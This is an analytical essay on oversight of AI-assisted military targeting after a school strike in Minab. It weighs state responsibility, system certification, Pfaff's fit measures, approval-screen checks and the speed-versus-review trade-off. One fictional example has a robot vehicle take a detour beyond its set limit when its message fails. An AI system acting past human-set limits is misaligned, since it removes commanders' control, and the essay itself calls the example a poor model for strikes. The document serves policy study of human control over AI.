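Holding people responsible for these decisions requires records. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used. If that is true, investigators could not establish which designers and users to question.

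A third position is that blame will fall on the nearest person if nobody does this work. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, she argues, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, but it had stuck open. An officer who reads "IRGC facility" on a screen faces a similar problem, because the label shows what someone once recorded, not what the building is now.

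Article 92 could produce this result, since it applies more easily to uniformed officers near the end of the process than to civilians near the beginning. But Elish's idea can also become an excuse. An officer with an hour and internet access had some ability to act, as did a commander who bypassed warnings. Whether operators are crumple zones depends on how much they could have done, which an inquiry has to establish in each case.

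Past American practice fits Elish's account only in part, because the operator did not always take the blame and sometimes no individual did. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The military disciplined 16 people for the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that the attack was unintentional. It punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

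A state can also be responsible for unlawful acts in war. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is poorly suited to giving the public the quick legal clarity it wants after civilians die. According to the article's subtitle, as it appears in Just Security's *Targeting*, individual accountability should not obscure the responsibility of the state. Under a rule dating from the 1907 Hague Convention, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and owes compensation for their violations. The United States could therefore owe the families in Minab compensation even if every person involved had a good defence to a criminal charge.

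Compensation from the treasury might do little to make the next commander more careful, and the families would struggle to get it. American courts rarely hear claims over combat abroad, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have consented.

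## Proposals for keeping human judgement in the approval of targets

Besides courts and compensation, which apply only after people have died, researchers, officials and critics have proposed ways to catch mistakes before a strike. These range from limits on which systems an armed force may use to changes in what a reviewer sees on screen. Most of the evidence for these proposals is indirect, because people who approve real targets rarely take part in published tests.

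### Deciding when a system may be used

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) suggest that before relying on a decision-support system, a commander should ask whether it has a well-defined scope, whether its data support its conclusions, and how well its operators understand its output.

A written scope would rule out uses that nobody has tested. A model that finds flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may fail in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Probasco and colleagues are also concerned about language models that companies present as an all-purpose "battle buddy" able to identify enemy units, draft plans and send commands to a drone. Operators who can type any request will probably make some that the developers never tested. Predictions of human behaviour need extra scrutiny, since even the weather, which follows known physical laws,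 can be predicted reliably only about a week ahead.

In Gaza, such a rule could have limited the use of Lavender's reported 90% accuracy figure to the cut-off at which staff had measured it. Officers who wanted a lower cut-off would have needed a new sample. Checking 300 names at an hour each takes about 38 eight-hour shifts, which is little work for a list of tens of thousands of people.

Users would also need training in a system's limits. A one-day course for all of Maven's more than 100,000 users would take about 400 working years in total, but only a fraction of them approve targets. The West Point and nine-country experiments give mixed evidence on whether training helps, and a short course might even do harm. Practice in which officers see the system fail is probably more useful than a lecture.

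An armed force could also refuse to buy a system until an independent tester had certified it on cases with known answers. The number of cases depends on the error rate the buyer will accept:

chance of seeing no errors = (1 − error rate)^(number of cases)

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 cases without a mistake. But a 1% error rate across the 13,000 targets attacked in Iran would mean 130 wrong targets. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, also without a mistake, which would require 1,500 hours of expert work if establishing the truth about each case takes half an hour.

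The military has accredited one of Maven's image models, so it can run a scheme of this kind. But a certificate soon goes out of date because the software keeps changing. In 2026 the Pentagon replaced the language model inside Maven within months. Testers would also have missed the fault behind the Minab strike unless they had included outdated records in their test cases, because the software processed the outdated record correctly.

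### Pfaff's three measures of fit

In *From Reliability to Fit*, C. Anthony Pfaff (2026), a retired colonel who directs the US Army War College Press, proposes judging whether the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures suits the environment it operates in. He thinks testing a model's reliability is not enough. Such testing works for a model that identifies tanks, because someone can check the picture. It works less well for plans, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a coincidence in the data.

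He divides this fit into three measures. The tank example below is adapted from his monograph, and the other examples apply his definitions to Minab.

| Measure | What it assesses | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | Whether the system finds relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, without excessive cost | The screen shows that the newest image behind a "naval facility" label is seven years old | The screen shows the label alone |
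| Inferential fit | Whether people and machines together produce plausible, coherent explanations that suit the situation and can guide action | Staff see oddly spaced tanks and look for evidence of a feint or of something the tanks are guarding | Staff accept the explanation that matched earlier cases |
| Output and adaptive fit | Whether those explanations lead to suitable, timely decisions, and whether feedback improves later ones | An analyst reports a playground and the target list changes that day | The report sits in a separate tool for seven years |

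Pfaff lists 13 metrics under these headings. Staffs would score them in every decision cycle and watch for declining scores. This should take less time than adding a check to every target, because many of the metrics describe the arrangement as a whole. Opinio Juris similarly argues for examining the whole targeting infrastructure, not only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military site.

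Pfaff's best argument against relying on a system's reliability comes from a book by John Zerilli and colleagues, who say that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Suppose a system makes errors in 10% of its recommendations and alert reviewers catch 90% of them. Errors then get through in 1% of cases. If a more reliable system makes errors in 2% of its recommendations but its bored reviewers catch only 30% of them, errors get through in 1.4% of cases. The more reliable system would still be safer if its reviewers caught more than half of its errors.

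The metrics themselves need more work before a staff could use them to approve or reject a system. For detecting unexpected changes, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of real changes that produce an alert):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 buildings on a target list have become civilian. One program finds 50 of them and raises 6 false alarms, while another finds 90 and raises 90 false alarms. Both have an F1 score of about 0.64, but the first leaves 50 civilian buildings on the list and the second leaves 10. A targeting staff would need to give missed civilian buildings far more weight than the unnecessary checks caused by false alarms.

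Another of Pfaff's standards could reward software for confirming what commanders already believe. He borrows the idea of "cognitive resonance", which measures how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. A warning about a school would have scored poorly with a commander who was sure that the Minab site was a naval building. Pfaff also wants soldiers to challenge machine output, but a high score could mean that the software had learned to agree with them.

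He does not report testing the measures. He also accepts that nobody can fully judge how good a decision is until after it is carried out. Without rehearsal, a staff could therefore discover poor adaptive fit only after a mistaken strike.

### Commanding a machine instead of controlling it

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" as an alternative to the older idea of "meaningful human control", which calls for a person to oversee a system directly and be able to intervene. They argue that close supervision wastes the speed of an autonomous system and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. Under their proposal, a commander would set the purpose, the limits and the conditions for reporting back, and the machine would work out the details. Western armies already aim to give human subordinates this kind of freedom, an approach they call mission command.

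The worked example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to ask before making any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

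A commander might tell the software to propose only buildings whose use someone had confirmed within the past 30 days, and to refer any site near a school to a specialist. This could reduce rushed approvals, because the commander would think carefully about one set of limits. But a badly chosen limit would affect every target on the list. The late approval in the story is also a poor model for an attack, because a commander can call back a vehicle but cannot undo a missile strike, so a system that proposes targets would have to stop when it could not reach a person.

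Hepworth and colleagues expect that the approach would require commanders to train extensively and designers to work closely with soldiers. They concede that the mutual trust on which mission command depends does not apply to machines. Their story illustrates the approach but does not test it. Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which does not set a single level of supervision for every weapon.

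### What the approval screen could require

Smaller changes to the software could address particular mistakes. The simplest is to show the age and source of every label. The choice of date matters, because the Minab school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target despite the analyst's concerns, according to a letter to the Pentagon published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). A screen that showed the date of the last review might have made the record look up to date. Reviewers need the date of the newest evidence that someone examined, along with any unresolved objection. The letter includes questions about the formal procedures for reporting such concerns and what happens to a target afterwards.

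Software could also hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Holbrook's participants answered first but still reversed more than half of their answers when a robot disagreed at random. The first answer would be more useful if any disagreement went to another person who did not know which answer came from the machine. Suppose a reviewer is right about 80% of targets, the machine is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree about 26% of targets and both be wrong about only 2%. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day, that would mean about 88 extra reviews a day, which would take about four people at 20 minutes per review. The reviewer would have to start from the images without the database label, or both answers could repeat the same mistake.

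A system could block approval of targets with low confidence scores. This would stop some doubtful image labels, but not wrong labels with high scores, like those from the Air Force's experimental model. Officers short of targets might lower the threshold, as one of the Israeli officers described. At Minab the stored label may have had no score, so a block based on the age of the evidence would have been more useful. If 400 sites on a list of 1,000 had no evidence from the past year, rechecking them at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours of work, or one shift for about 13 people.

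Organisers could measure reviewers' attention by planting false targets among the real ones. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. If 2% of 340 daily proposals were false, a week would produce about 50 tests. A team that caught 40 of them would have a catch rate of about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. Frequent tests might also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare, which would address part of Zerilli's concern.

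Errors planted to test reviewers would have to resemble real mistakes, including old records with correct coordinates, because a team that catches every absurd target could still approve a strike on a school. Planting them in a live system would be dangerous, since Maven can send an artillery fire order automatically after approval, and a reviewer who missed a planted error could start an attack on it. It would be safer to run the tests in exercises or in a separate queue with no connection to weapons.

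### Central Command's changes after Minab

The military has adopted some such measures. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff now use more public information about civilian activity near targets, and Central Command has strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

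These changes address the known causes of the mistake better than a general promise to keep a human in the loop, since a search of public sources could have found the school. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Unless someone has a duty to correct the wrong entry, a flag could stop one strike and leave the error in place for the next planner. The article gives no error rates for the new checks and reports that some defence officials still fear deadly mistakes from outdated intelligence.

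The software also has fewer specialists to support it. Central Command's civilian harm team has shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). At 340 targets a day, ten people working eight-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes per target, and one person would have less than a minute and a half.

Rebuilding these teams is therefore another option. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) describes a Pentagon programme that ran from 2022 to 2025. It called for real-time maps of where civilians were and detailed analysis of the risks before an attack. Current and former officials told her that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year, though some may be defending their own work.

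Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause in attacks, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. After Minab, the military had signs within a week that it was responsible. At the campaign's average pace, American forces would have attacked about 2,400 more targets in that week. A complete halt would have given Iran time to move weapons and repair damage. Pausing only strikes on fixed sites with similarly old records would have helped Iran much less and addressed the same fault.

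### Does a second model give an independent check?

An AI model that checks targets recommended by other software will catch fewer errors if both use the same data. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But they might both use a database that has wrong records for 8% of sites, and each misread 2% of the correct records. Each model would still be wrong about 10% of the time, but both would be wrong about 8% of the time, because the second model would catch most of the first model's misreadings but none of the database's errors.

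Using a different company's model would not change this, because the shared record causes most of the errors. Even with separate records, two models may make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar images. Reviewers may also check less carefully when they see two positive results, in which case the extra model could do more harm than good.

Albergotti's sources had in mind a model that would read recent images, public maps and school websites. This would be a better check. Suppose 63 sites on a list of 1,000 have become civilian, as in the earlier example of ageing records. If the check finds 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the military sites, people will have 91 sites to investigate, of which 44 are civilian. The check will miss the other 19 civilian sites, perhaps because they have no website or look the same from above as they did before.

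An enemy could exploit such a check by inventing a school online to protect a barracks. An alert should therefore prompt someone to look for more evidence, rather than automatically remove the site from the target list. Treating the lack of a website as proof that a building is military would be a worse error.

### What extra checks cost in speed

The main military objection to these proposals is that an enemy who skips the checks will act first. A speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor, said that attacking within seconds of detection, instead of hours, makes an adversary obsolete. The Pentagon has made speed official policy, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports on a memo calling for faster AI-enabled decisions.

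Speed clearly helps in some cases, such as warning a crew that is flying towards an air defence missile. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites a general who said that AI had cut the time it took to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The same speed is harder to justify for approving attacks, because a false target can lead to civilian deaths, whereas a false warning usually only makes a crew take a detour.

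The cost of a delay also depends on whether the target can leave. If a launcher is equally likely to move at any moment, then:

chance that it is still there = e^(−delay ÷ average time before it moves)

If launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average, about 15% of them will leave during a five-minute check and about 63% during a half-hour check. Those that leave may later fire at someone, so a commander has good reason to keep the check short. A commander can spend half an hour checking a building without losing the target, unless the people or equipment inside are about to leave.

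Staff can check fixed sites before a war begins, even though the opening strikes depend on surprise and must hit those sites together. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, which nine people could finish by working eight hours a day for a week. The United States spent weeks adding sites to its lists before it attacked Iran, so for buildings like the one in Minab, the shortage was more of people assigned to check than of time.

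A rule that exempts urgent targets from the full check could fail if officers call every target urgent. One safeguard would be to require officers to cite recent evidence, such as a launcher seen in the courtyard that morning, before they skip the check on a building. An old label saying "naval facility" would not be enough.
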